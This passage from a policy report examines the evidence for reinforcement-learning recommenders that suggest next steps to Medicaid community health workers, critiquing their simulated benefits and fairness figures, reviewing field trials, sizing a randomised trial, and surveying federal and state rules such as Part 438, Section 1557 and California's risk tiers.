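Substance use support makes up 26% of SARSA's recommendations but less than 0.1% of staff decisions, which also makes the simulation less reliable. If each of the 2,222 members in the training set had ten recorded decisions, there would be at most 22 examples of this action. The transition model would have to predict what happens afterwards from about that many examples.

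Statistical weighting does not solve the problem. The doubly robust analysis gives more weight to records of actions that staff rarely chose in similar circumstances, so that a few cases can stand in for many. If staff choose an action once in a thousand decisions, each record of it counts a thousand times. The estimate then depends heavily on what happened to a handful of people.

Basu and colleagues offer a clinical explanation. In their chart review, staff often treated anxiety or depression without addressing the substance use that contributed to it, and SARSA detected the underlying problem. This may well be partly right, given how common substance use disorders were among the members. But a worker who helps someone enter treatment may record the work as mental health support or as a referral. If so, part of the gap comes from labelling, and the software would be recommending something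 staff already do.

A vendor can investigate this without a trial by counting the records that support each action, by state and type of worker, and recalculating the benefit without substance use support as an option. If most of the 12 points disappear, the claimed benefit depends mainly on the action with the least evidence.

The chart review of 200 cases in which SARSA and the care team disagreed found that the model was better at recognising how poor housing worsens breathing problems and how a lack of food complicates diabetes. Yet SARSA recommended housing help in only 3% of cases, compared with 10% for staff, and food help in 1%, compared with 9%. Even if SARSA chose the right people more accurately, these low rates are hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results, which attributes 65% of the total reduction to cases where medical and social needs interact.

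The number needed to treat was 4.2 among members with the combinations SARSA identified (housing and breathing problems, or food insecurity and diabetes), which means a reduction of about 24 percentage points in this group. If this group accounts for 65% of the overall 12-point reduction, it must make up about a third of all members. But housing and food together account for only 4% of SARSA's recommendations. Either each of these members had many decisions and received housing or food help at just one or two of them, or most of the group's benefit came from some other action.

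The review is also weak evidence that the recommendations were right. Two coders with backgrounds in medicine and social science agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82). But the paper does not describe hiding from them which recommendation came from the model, and both could have accepted the same explanation in its favor. A stronger review would remove the labels and ask experienced community health workers from outside the company which next step they would prefer.

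### Fairness and what the model learns to predict

Basu and colleagues measured fairness by equalised odds discrepancy, the largest gap between groups in either true positive or false positive rates, and set their own acceptable limit at 5%. SARSA scored 3.8% for gender, down from 5.3% under the care teams' decisions, and 5.6% for race and ethnicity, down from 8.9%. Basu and colleagues correctly present both results as improvements, but the figure for race and ethnicity is above their limit.

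The article is also unclear about what these percentages measure. A true positive rate is the share of people with an outcome whom a test flagged. SARSA instead picks one of nine actions, and the article does not explain what would count as a true positive. Elsewhere it describes the same numbers as disparities in acute event rates.

The groups are also very small. Only 33 of the 3,175 members were Asian, so a test set of a tenth of the members would include about three Asian, 16 Hispanic and 38 Black members. One Asian member's emergency visit would change that group's event rate by about 33 percentage points. Another 69% of the members fall under "other or multiple races", a category too broad for anyone to tell which groups the tool serves badly.

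Buyers should check the race data before looking at any fairness score. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations*, which covers care management in the same two states, lists 60% of its Washington members and 45% of its Virginia members as Asian and has no row for White members. A coding error is by far the most likely explanation. Recorded health also differed greatly between the states. Substance use disorder, for example, was recorded for 9.2% of the Virginia members and 1.9% of the Washington members, so a model trained on pooled data could partly learn which state someone lives in.

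The best-known case of bias in care management came from the choice of what to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial risk score that a large academic hospital used to select patients for extra help. The score predicted cost, and less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, they had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically referred patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

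Doctors had some discretion over who joined, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The doctors therefore made about a tenth of the correction possible without changing the score. A plan should not count on its workers' judgement to repair a model that predicts the wrong outcome.

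SARSA's reward is based mainly on acute care events, which are closer than cost to what a care team wants to prevent. But an event is recorded only if the member reaches a hospital. A member who has no transport, or who distrusts hospitals after a bad experience, can be seriously ill and still look like a success in the data. Basu and colleagues credit the improvement in fairness to diverse training data, the use of social needs in the model and the mask that blocks unsuitable actions, but they did not remove each in turn to see which mattered.

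### What the three later designs achieved

In their HACO results, Basu and colleagues describe the difference between the harm rate for all decisions (1.82%) and the rate for those below the threshold (1.15%) as a relative reduction of 36.8%. But this reduction doesn't reflect any avoided emergency visits. The second rate is lower because it leaves out the decisions that involved the highest-risk members, just as a hospital's death rate would fall if it stopped counting intensive care patients.

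The researchers used fitted Q evaluation to test whether HACO's recommendations were better than usual practice. This method estimates Q for a given policy by starting with a rough guess and updating it several times, using each recorded reward and the estimated value of what the policy would do next. The policy's value is the average of these estimates at the start of members' records. In these datasets, a value of zero means no harm, and more negative values mean more harm.

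HACO's value was similar to that of behaviour cloning, a model that imitates past staff decisions. This model predicted the staff's action correctly about 11.1% of the time, which is no better than random guessing among nine actions would do on average. The recorded facts it used evidently explain very little about why staff acted as they did, which makes it difficult to adjust for their reasons.

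FG-FARL also tied with imitation. Basu and colleagues estimated its value at −0.165941 when it used a separate threshold for each age group, compared with −0.165938 for imitation. They explain that harm is rare in the data, that the evaluation uses few facts about each member, and that the policies mostly agree with what staff did. They reasonably warn against reading too much into the tie, but an evaluation that can't detect differences between policies also gives no evidence that the new one is better.

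Basu and colleagues also tried a more flexible method, conservative Q-learning, as a check. Its estimated values ranged from −4.3 to +4.2 across nine runs. Six were positive, which is impossible because the best possible outcome in this dataset scores zero. They describe these estimates as unstable and rely on the simpler method, although its evaluation could barely distinguish the policies.

Estimated outcomes under FG-FARL still differed between racial groups. In a sample of 2,000 records, the estimated value was −0.123 for Black members and −0.206 for members in the "other" race group, and a simpler fairness-adjusted imitation model gave the same figures. The HACO study found similar differences in recorded outcomes. Its age and race groups add up to about 266,000 people, but the dataset contains only 168,126, so some people must appear in more than one group.

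TTL+ITD has the largest estimated benefit of the three, with a value of about −0.00007, compared with −0.165 for imitating past practice. Taken literally, this means it would eliminate more than 99.9% of the harm expected under usual practice. Basu and colleagues accept this interpretation and write that the policy is predicted to avoid the harms captured in their reward. The policy would supposedly take almost no staff effort (0.05 units, compared with 17.1 for imitation).

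No choice between texting, calling and visiting could prevent nearly every emergency visit in a population with complex needs. The effort figure is just as implausible, because it is lower than the figure for the kinds of contact that take the least effort. With the same zero penalty on effort, an appendix table gives a much more ordinary value of −0.131 and an expected effort of 16.0. That would be about a fifth less harm than imitation for nearly the same amount of work.

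Both strange figures could arise if the safety check rejects every action for a member and the evaluation counts this as doing nothing, with zero effort and zero harm. A buyer could check this by asking how often the policy selected no action. The other estimates are also unstable. Imitation of past practice should have the same value whatever the recommender's settings, yet it scores −0.165 in the main comparison and between −0.068 and −0.090 in a set of quicker runs. Changing how the researchers ran the evaluation therefore shifted this estimate by more than most of the gaps between policies.

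The TTL+ITD paper has no results by race or sex because anonymizing the records had removed that information. Basu and colleagues plan pilots with matched comparison groups and describe prospective evaluation as the decisive next step.

### What happened in the field

The closest thing to a field test of these ideas examined whom to contact rather than what to do next. Sheth and colleagues followed 9,266 high-risk adults at Seattle-area clinics where some teams switched from ranking patients by risk to ranking them by predicted benefit. Relative to the clinics that did not switch, acute care visits fell by 92.4 per 1,000 member-months, almost half of the 187.5 the researchers had expected without the change. The result is more credible because staff did not know which ranking they were using and lower-risk patients outside the programme showed no comparable change.

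Still, this is a very large effect for a change in the order of a list, especially since both groups of clinics reached and engaged similar shares of their patients. About 31% of patients engaged, and the reduction among them was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months. If the whole effect came through those patients, the reduction across all patients should have been about 64, not 92.4. Nearly a third of the improvement therefore seems to have occurred among people who never completed an encounter with the care team.

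Something else about the clinics may have changed at the same time. Waymark and Providence, the health system that runs the clinics, chose which ones would switch, partly based on operational readiness. A clinic that is ready for a new system may also have better managers and fewer vacancies. Sheth and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor would need to be associated with both the choice of clinic and acute care visits by a ratio of at least 1.5 to explain away the result. They regard that as substantial, but a ratio of 1.5 seems possible.

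Randomised trials of community health workers give a better sense of how large the benefit might be. In Detroit, researchers randomly assigned 2,457 Medicaid members who had frequent emergency visits or an avoidable hospital stay to usual care or a community health worker programme run by three health plans. The group offered the programme had 4% fewer emergency visits (a rate ratio of 0.96) and 15% higher outpatient costs. Inpatient and total costs did not differ. The benefit was modest, and the higher outpatient spending may be a good sign for people who had not been seeing a doctor.

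Part of the reason for the small effect is that workers could not reach most of the members. They contacted 284 of the nearly 1,400 people assigned to the programme, and only about half of those 284 completed an assessment and a plan, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Medicaid health plan community health workers have positive impact on care*. Contact details were out of date, the workers' hours clashed with members' jobs, and some members were suspicious of the call. Recommending the right next step would not help members whom workers cannot reach.

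Help with social needs has produced savings on a similar scale. A federal programme screened over a million people with Medicare or Medicaid for problems such as unstable housing and connected those at higher risk to local services. Healthcare Innovation's *Accountable Health Communities Led to Savings, Addressed SDOH* (2026) reports that this help lowered total spending by 3–7%, and CMS's *Innovation Insight* (2026) puts the net savings at over $200 million. These figures measure spending, so they can't be compared directly with SARSA's 20.7%, but they suggest what to expect from a successful programme.

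Trials that used predictions to select patients for case management have been more disappointing. Duru, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients*, analysed 93,379 adults whom an insurer's models had identified as likely to stay in the top 5% of spenders. Nurses phoned those in the treatment group, and 26% took part. After a year, the two groups did not differ in emergency visits, hospital admissions or total cost. The researchers also found no benefit among the people who took part because of the offer, so better recruitment alone would probably not have made the programme effective. These patients had commercial insurance and were helped mostly by phone, so the trial is a less direct guide to home visits in Medicaid.

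Two smaller trials studied Medicaid patients. *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (2022) found that monthly costs rose by $1,933 less per member in the programme group than in the control group. Emergency visits and admissions fell, but by amounts that chance could explain. *Utilization by High-Cost, High-Need Medicaid Patients Receiving Social Worker Care Coordination* (2026) reports a Boston trial that used a machine learning algorithm to find eligible patients. Patients with a social worker as coordinator had more hospital admissions than the control group and no fewer emergency visits. The researchers suggest these patients may have been catching up on missed care.

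The Boston result has a serious problem because the two groups compared were no longer equivalent. The researchers left 49 of the 147 patients assigned to the programme out of the analysis, for reasons such as being unreachable, refusing, having a serious mental illness or having died. But they kept everyone in the control group, including people who would have been just as hard to enrol. The rise in admissions could therefore partly reflect which programme patients remained in the analysis.

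Before-and-after comparisons generally make programmes look much better than trials do. *A Novel Intervention for Medicaid Beneficiaries with Complex Needs* (2025) found 52% fewer emergency visits in the year after 568 Californians joined a programme than in the year before. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of that drop would have happened anyway. People tend to enter such programmes after an unusually bad period, and many would have improved without help. Kangovi, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence-Based Community Health Worker Program Addresses Unmet Social Needs*, warn that this effect has probably inflated many estimates of return on investment. In the Camden Coalition trial, admissions fell sharply after patients enrolled, but about as much in the control group.

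Frontline health workers were already using algorithms in the early 2000s. *Outside the Exam Room* describes Project Sugar 2, which randomised 542 African Americans in a Baltimore managed care organisation in 2001–2003. Nurse case managers and community health workers used clinical algorithms and action plans to decide how often to follow up. Their patients had 23% fewer emergency visits at 24 months than patients who received occasional phone counselling and mailings, though blood sugar control was no better. Because these patients got both the workers and the algorithms, the trial cannot separate their effects. To measure the effect of a recommender alone, a trial has to give both groups the same workers.

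Waymark appears to have published no such trial by early December 2026. In *Episode 4 of The 80 Million Podcast*, Batniji, Boozang and Cohen write that the company builds randomised trials into its contracts, but they give no results. Batniji is a co-author of the three later recommender papers. MedCity News' *New Study Shows That Waymark Reduces ED, Hospital Visits for Medicaid Patients* (2024) covers an evaluation of the company's whole service, which again cannot isolate the recommender's effect. In a February 2026 press release, Waymark said its technology "recommends what interventions to provide", but the accuracy figures it listed, from 80% to over 90%, were for predicting hospital and emergency visits or identifying who would benefit from outreach. A buyer should ask for evidence on the recommendations themselves.

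### Designing a trial that could answer the question

Before any worker sees the tool, a plan can run it silently for a few months. The software produces recommendations from live data while workers carry on as usual, and a reviewer compares the recommendations with what the workers did. This can reveal whether the tool recommends services that no longer exist or substance use support for people with no sign of a problem. It cannot show that following the recommendations would help, because no one acts on them during the test.

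The plan needs to randomise to measure the benefit. Randomising whole workers or teams requires more people than randomising individual members, but it avoids much of the problem that a worker who sees recommendations for half of a caseload may start to apply the same ideas to the other half. Both groups should have similar staff, caseloads and services, with the recommendations as the only difference.

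The number of members depends on the size of the effect the trial has to detect. For two equal groups, a standard formula is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of members in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to have an acute care event, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting the effect if it is real. For SARSA's figures of 58% and 46%, the formula gives 1.974² ÷ 0.0144, or about 271 members per group.

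Members who share a worker tend to have similar outcomes, since one worker may be more skilled or cover a neighbourhood with better services. Each extra member on the same caseload therefore adds less information than a member from a new caseload, so statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of members per worker and ρ (rho), the intracluster correlation, measures how alike their outcomes are. With 20 members per worker and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so each group needs about 528 members and 27 workers.

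Smaller effects require far larger trials:

| Effect to detect | Event rates | Members per group, ignoring clustering | Members per group, with clustering | Workers per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA's full estimate | 58% vs 46% | 271 | 528 | 27 |
| Half of that estimate | 58% vs 52% | about 1,080 | about 2,100 | about 105 |
| A 4% relative reduction | 58% vs 55.7% | about 7,150 | about 13,900 | about 700 |

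The middle row is realistic even if the simulation is correct, because workers might follow only half of the recommendations. The last row uses the size of the Detroit result, although that trial counted visits instead of people with at least one event. Its value is also close to the low end of SARSA's confidence interval, which was 2.2 points.

A large plan, or a contractor that operates in several states, could run a trial with 54 workers. That trial could confirm or rule out an effect as large as the one Waymark has simulated. It would probably miss a 4% reduction, which might still be worth having if the software is cheap. Detecting a reduction that small would take 1,400 workers, more than almost any single programme could enrol, so several plans would have to pool their results or accept a decision based on weaker evidence.

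These figures also hold only if every member remains in the claims data. If a fifth of them lose Medicaid coverage and drop out of the data, the first trial needs about 660 members per group instead of 528. Hospital notification feeds like the one Sheth and colleagues used can help, because they come directly from hospitals and emergency departments. With these feeds, the outcome also doesn't depend on what workers choose to write down.

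Whoever runs the trial should keep every assigned member in the analysis, including those the workers never reach, and set the main outcome before the trial starts. The software should also log whether each worker followed the recommendation. If event rates are the same in both groups, the log will help show whether the advice was no better than the workers' own choices or whether workers rarely followed it. Waymark earns more when hospital use falls, and its researchers hold stock options, so a health plan has good reason to have an independent group do the analysis.

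## Federal and state rules that reach these tools

No Medicaid regulation requires a plan to run such a trial before its workers start using a recommender. Most of the federal rules concern the care a plan owes its members, regardless of who or what sets the order of the work. If a tool leads staff to skip required care, the plan has broken its contract with the state and can't blame the software. A separate civil rights rule covers decision tools directly. Some states also have AI laws, but those that concern health plans mostly cover software that helps deny treatment, which a recommender for community health workers doesn't do.

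### Duties that a low ranking does not remove

The federal managed care rules are in Part 438 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the current online edition (eCFR), a plan must tell each member how to contact the person or entity that coordinates their care. It must make its best effort to screen every new member's needs within 90 days of enrolment, and try again if the first attempt fails. It must also coordinate care when a member leaves hospital, and link its services with those of community and social support providers.

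These duties apply to members in every risk tier. Suppose Denise has just joined the plan, the outreach recommender picks a text message because texts take little staff time, and her number is disconnected. The plan must still try to reach her again. A manager who raises the penalty on staff effort should therefore check that the software cannot recommend "no further contact" for a new member whom nobody has screened.

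Plans have additional duties to members with special health care needs, a group that each state defines. Plans must assess these members comprehensively, and some states also require a treatment plan. Staff must review the treatment plan at least every 12 months, when the member's needs or circumstances change significantly, or when the member asks. If Denise falls into this group, starting insulin and having to leave her sister's home by Friday could both count as significant changes. Staff would still have to review her treatment plan even if the tool recommended watchful waiting that week.

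Plans must also adopt practice guidelines based on sound clinical evidence or a consensus of providers, and their decisions in areas the guidelines cover must be consistent with them. If a plan's diabetes guideline calls for a follow-up call soon after a member starts insulin, a recommender that repeatedly suggests something else steers staff away from the plan's own policy. Someone should compare the software's recommendations with the guidelines before launch. But where no guideline exists, which Basu and colleagues argue is common in community health work, this rule provides no check on the software.

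Finally, each plan needs a quality programme that can detect both overuse and underuse of services. States and plans usually take underuse to mean missed check-ups or screenings, but a plan can also use the programme to check whether members whom an algorithm ranks low receive less help than they need.

### Contractors, vendors and the right to inspect

A plan that delegates care management must put the contractor's tasks and reporting duties in writing, along with a way to end the delegation or otherwise deal with poor performance. The contractor must agree that the state, CMS and federal inspectors may audit its records and computer systems, and those of its own contractors, where they relate to the plan's Medicaid work. This right lasts until ten years after the contract ends or an audit finishes, whichever is later.

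If a care management company rents its recommender from a software firm, inspectors can also ask to see the software firm's systems. Members and their advocates don't have that right, and MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) reports that payers often cite intellectual property when advocates ask to examine an automated tool.

The right to inspect is of little use if nobody kept the records. An inspector who asks in 2033 why the software recommended that a worker phone Denise instead of visiting her will need the model version, the data it had about her and the settings in force that day, including the penalty on staff effort. Part 438 does not explicitly require vendors to store this information, so the plan should require it in the contract.

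### What the state must watch

Federal rules in the eCFR require every state to monitor its whole managed care programme, including case management, information systems, and appeals and grievances. Before a plan begins work, the state must complete a readiness review covering care coordination and the plan's oversight of its contractors. Each year the state sends CMS a report on every managed care programme it runs.

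A readiness review is a good opportunity for the state to ask about a recommender, but most plans will adopt recommenders when no review is due. The rules require a review when a managed care programme is new, when the state has not contracted with the plan before, or when an existing plan takes on new groups of members. Adopting a recommender in the third year of a contract does not require a review, and the state may never learn about it.

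CMS's *Medicaid and CHIP Managed Care Monitoring and Oversight* (2026), a bulletin of 12 March, reminds states of these duties. It recommends that they watch for abrupt changes in how often a plan refuses to authorise services, compare refusal rates between plans, and review a sample of decisions. The bulletin follows a study of 115 plans in which federal inspectors found that most states did not routinely check whether refusals were appropriate, even at plans with very high refusal rates. CMS has also begun its own oversight reviews, starting with how four states use sanctions against plans.

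The bulletin creates no new duty for recommenders, and a refusal rate cannot show that a plan has stopped visiting some of its members. But a state could easily adapt the method. It could ask each plan how many members in each tier had a visit, a call or only a text, then look for sudden changes and for plans that differ sharply from the rest. Combining the results would take more effort because the performance data that states already collect are scattered across several reports, as MACPAC notes in another chapter of its June 2026 report. MACPAC favours a public database that links them.

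### Discrimination through decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including those run by state Medicaid agencies and their plans. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule whose section 92.210 applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024).

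According to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a law firm's summary, the definition covers paper flowcharts as well as software, and tools that assess a patient's health or recommend care. The tool must support clinical decision-making. A recommender that weighs diabetes support against housing help very probably qualifies. One that only chooses between a text and a call is a less clear case, but a plan would be unwise to rely on that distinction when the choice determines who gets a visit.

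Besides the ban itself, the rule says plans must make continuing, reasonable efforts both to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* gives 1 May 2025 as the compliance date. Since most health risk models use age or sex, a plan's list of such tools is likely to be long.

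SARSA belongs on the list because it uses members' demographic data. FG-FARL needs particular care because a plan can set its separate risk thresholds by race. A plan should get legal advice before using that option.

Checking inputs is a first step, but it can miss bias. The hospital risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a plan that looked only for a race variable would not have found the score's bias.

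In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi voided several provisions of the 2024 rule to the extent that they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity, according to HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2 June 2026). Section 92.210 is not one of them, and HHS states that the other provisions remain in force.

In 2025 the American College of Radiology described HHS's intentions for enforcing section 92.210 as unclear, after the department reorganised and took down several compliance resources. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), published on 30 November, reports that the Trump administration has rescinded equity requirements for health AI. A policy change does not by itself repeal a regulation, so plans should keep complying with section 92.210 unless a court or a new rule removes it.

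### MACPAC on automated denials

The most detailed federal proposals on automation in Medicaid concern prior authorisation, the approval a plan must give before it covers a service. Suppose Denise's doctor asks the plan to cover a continuous glucose monitor. If the plan refuses or approves less than the doctor requested, Part 438 requires that "an individual who has appropriate expertise" make the decision. The plan must send Denise written reasons, usually within seven days of the request. She then has 60 days to appeal, can see her case file for free, and can ask for a state hearing if the appeal fails.

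The word "individual" suggests a human, but the regulation doesn't mention automation. MACPAC interviewed states, plans, software vendors, providers and member representatives, and found that all the states and plans used some automation, most often fixed clinical rules rather than AI. Some tools approved requests with no human involved. Interviewees said none of the tools refused a request on medical grounds, although one state's system automatically rejected requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information.

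In June 2026 MACPAC made four recommendations:

- CMS should issue guidance that automated tools alone may not refuse or reduce a service on grounds of medical necessity. A person with suitable expertise would have to review each such decision and base it on the member's own needs.
- CMS should extend the requirement for an expert human decision to fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays providers directly.
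- CMS should explain how states can use their existing powers, including readiness reviews, external quality reviews and annual reports, to oversee plans' automation.
- States should amend their contracts so that plans disclose where they use automation in coverage and authorisation, and how they test and oversee it.

The Congressional Budget Office expects none of these to affect direct federal spending on Medicaid. They are advice that neither CMS nor the states have to follow.

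The evidence that automation increases refusals is limited. A Senate investigation found that the refusal rate for post-acute care at one Medicare Advantage plan (a private plan for people with Medicare) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the plan was introducing automation. The timing suggests a link, but MACPAC acknowledges that no study has compared refusal rates with and without automation. The argument for disclosure is stronger because no state interviewed had, or was planning, a way to collect data on how plans use automation in authorisation. Some said they would notice only if their refusal figures changed markedly.

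### When software quietly lowers a member's priority

Suppose Denise asks for nothing. Her risk score falls after a quiet month, she moves from the high tier to the medium-rising tier, and the worker who would have visited sends a text instead. Nobody has refused her anything, she receives no letter, and she may never learn that a visit was possible.

Whether Denise can appeal depends on how Part 438 defines an "adverse benefit determination". The definition covers refusing or limiting a requested service, reducing or ending a service the plan had already authorised, and failing to provide services within the state's time limits. Moving down a list is not, on its own, any of these. It could become one if the plan had authorised monthly visits for Denise and staff stopped them because of the software's ranking, or if the delay made the plan miss a state deadline. A plan should therefore stop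 its software from cutting back authorised services until a person has checked whether the member is owed a notice.

In other cases Denise can file a grievance, a complaint about anything other than an adverse benefit determination. She can file at any time, by phone or in writing, and the plan must resolve it within 90 days. States must use plans' grievance logs to improve their programmes. But people rarely complain about not getting a visit if they did not know one was possible.

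There is a reasonable case for regulating these rankings lightly. Texts, calls and visits carry little clinical risk in themselves. Some members have always come last because care teams lack time for everyone, and a supervisor who ranks members from memory sends no notices either. In a plan with 200,000 members where 5% change tier each month, requiring formal notices would mean sending 10,000 letters a month, mostly about changes that make no practical difference. To avoid this, a plan might go back to a cruder method that the rule doesn't cover, such as calling whoever cost the most last year.

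The first argument for stronger rules is that Denise has fewer protections here than when the plan refuses her a glucose monitor, although losing the visits might harm her more. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) warns that patients, clinicians and regulators often cannot see how such systems work or whether meaningful human oversight took place. Even if Denise saw her own ranking, she couldn't tell whether it was unfair, because the kind of bias Obermeyer and colleagues found becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of people. KFF points out that algorithms that use past spending to measure need are more likely to underserve low-income patients, who are nearly all of Medicaid's enrollees.

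In a similar dispute about prior authorisation, insurers say that their AI never refuses care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter replies that this is technically true, but that the technology selects which requests get the scrutiny that can end in refusal. Sutter works for a company that handles billing for providers, so she has a stake in the dispute. Her point still applies to care management, where the software can determine which members a worker ever considers.

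The payment rules also have a gap. A plan may not pay the people who review service requests in a way that rewards them for refusing necessary care, but that protection covers "utilization management", which would not normally include choosing whom to visit. A contractor on shared savings gains when members stay out of hospital, so it has a good reason to help those at high risk. But it also pays for staff time, which gives it a financial reason to set a high penalty on visits, and no federal rule limits that penalty.

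On balance, a lowered priority deserves as much scrutiny as a refusal, but mostly at the level of groups rather than individuals. MACPAC's recommendation on disclosure would transfer easily, because a state could add the words "and care management" to the same contract clause. The plan would then report which tools rank members or recommend actions, what they predict, how the plan tests them, and how contact rates differ by race, age and disability. MACPAC's recommendation on human review transfers less well. A person already decides what to do for each member who appears on a worker's screen, and there are far too many other members to review one by one. Each month, a plan could instead have a nurse check a random sample of the members who don't appear, plus all those who have recently left hospital.

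### State laws, contracts and federal pre-emption

By December 2025 seven states had laws on automation in prior authorisation, according to MACPAC. Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas require a human to review every adverse decision by a health plan. California and Maryland also forbid decisions based solely on group data and require tools to use the patient's own clinical information. The seventh state, Indiana, requires plans to publish their authorisation requirements and their approval and refusal rates.

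These laws would give Denise little protection if software moved her down an outreach list, because they concern authorisation. The states passed them under their power to regulate commercial insurance, so a Medicaid plan needs to check whether its state's law applies to it. The laws in California, Illinois and Texas cover fixed rules as well as AI, while those in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. If a plan used a tool like HACO, which is made of simple statistical formulas, for authorisation, it could be unclear whether an AI-only law covered it.

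Other measures may affect a recommender indirectly. Twenty-five states have adopted the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and the association is piloting a tool to help regulators examine insurers' systems. *AI State Snapshot* (Galbreath and McCullough, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that sets transparency requirements and protects people in employment decisions involving AI. It also reports that Pennsylvania has a task force and a public complaint system for AI bots that practise a profession without a licence. The Pennsylvania measures may be relevant to a plan that lets a language-model agent phone members in the role of a nurse care manager.

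General AI statutes can also apply. Colorado's, passed in 2024, covers systems that play a substantial part in decisions about health care services. Legislators have since postponed it, so plans there should check the version in force. The Texas statute took effect on 1 January 2026.

The federal government is trying to limit such laws. MACPAC describes an executive order that directs the Secretary of Commerce and the Attorney General to identify and act against state AI rules they consider onerous. The administration has also called on Congress to override state AI laws, but KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) described Congress in May as still considering AI legislation. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so plans have to follow the state laws in force until Congress or a court acts.

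States can probably rely more on contract terms than on new statutes, because a state already decides what it buys from a plan and can ask about algorithms without regulating the AI industry in general. NASHP, an organisation that supports state health officials, reports that Pennsylvania's Medicaid agency began by asking plans how they used algorithms, what results they saw, and which proxies they relied on (stand-in measures, such as spending used in place of need). The agency found that the plans' approaches were inconsistent and started working with them on steps to reduce bias. California has gone further by setting statewide requirements for risk tiers. A state that amends its contract must send the new version to CMS, and since 1 July 2026 it has had to do so through a single online portal, according to *Issue #278* of the newsletter from Sellers Dorsey, a consultancy.

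### Industry guides and accreditation

Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of public and private organisations, released guides to AI in Medicaid on 11 May 2026. They address enrolment and eligibility decisions, an understandable focus with work requirements about to begin. BriefGlance's *AI in Medicaid* (2026) presents them as safeguards against people losing coverage for procedural reasons. A plan can borrow their emphasis on fairness and human oversight, but should not treat them as a standard for recommenders.

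Accreditation standards come closer to covering these tools. NCQA, the main accreditor of health plans, expects a plan to sort its whole membership into groups for targeted help at least once a year and to assess its sorting method for racial bias. Many states require their Medicaid plans to hold NCQA accreditation, which can make this a contractual duty. However, the standard covers how plans sort members, not the choice of what a worker should do next. URAC, another accreditor, launched a programme for health care AI in 2025 that covers both developers and users. Such certification can show that a vendor has sensible procedures, but not that its recommendations help members.

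### Who must do what

Part 438 applies directly to states and plans, and to vendors through their contracts. Supervisors have no separate duties under it, but they do much of the work that keeps a plan in compliance. The last column lists steps that federal rules do not require.

| Who | Must do now | Should also do |
|---|---|---|
| State Medicaid agency | Monitor case management, grievances and appeals; review new plans' readiness, including care coordination and oversight of contractors; report to CMS each year; comply with Section 1557 | Require plans to disclose recommenders and ranking tools; compare contact rates across tiers, groups and plans |
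| Managed care plan | Try to screen new members within 90 days; give each member a contact for care coordination; look for underuse of services; have a qualified person make any decision to refuse or reduce a requested service; identify tools that use protected characteristics and reduce the risk of discrimination; answer for its contractors | Check recommendations against its own practice guidelines; review a sample of members whom the software ranks low; approve any change to the settings |
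| Contractor or software vendor | Carry out delegated tasks as the plan's contract with the state requires; open relevant records and systems to government auditors for at least ten years after the contract ends | Store each recommendation with the model version and settings behind it; tell the plan before changing either |
| Supervisor | Carry out the plan's duties: make sure staff repeat failed screening attempts, pass on grievances, and send refusals of requested services to a qualified reviewer | Stop the software from cutting authorised visits without a human check; tell workers when staff cost has affected a recommendation |

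## California's statewide risk tiers, a worked case of state oversight

Every month, California's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) uses its own algorithm to sort members of Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, into low, medium-rising and high-risk tiers, and sends the results to their plans. From 1 January 2027, the plans must use these tiers to decide whom to contact. Medi-Cal had just over 14 million members in March 2026, according to *Medi-Cal enrollment drops by 730,000*, from the trade publication Becker's. A high-risk tier of 10% would contain about 1.4 million people.

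California law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires any algorithm for assessing members' risk to be comparable and standardised. The algorithm must also counter racial and other biases by considering how sick people are relative to the care they use, along with risk factors other than cost and past use. This addresses the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in a score that predicted cost. DHCS must report the measures its algorithm uses.

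### What the tiers measure

DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) describes the RSST algorithm, which consists of thirteen models: five for adults, five for children, and three for pregnancy and the year after it. The adult and child models cover adverse events, social risk and underutilisation (going without care that a member probably needs). The models were trained on eight years of claims and enrolment records for more than 15 million people. Each predicts whether a member will have at least one of the outcomes on that model's list in the next 12 months.

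The table shows the adult models, with figures for January 2023.

| Adult model | Examples of outcomes | Adults who had an outcome | Adults flagged as high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical adverse events | Death, unplanned hospital admission, three or more emergency visits | 8% | 2.1% |
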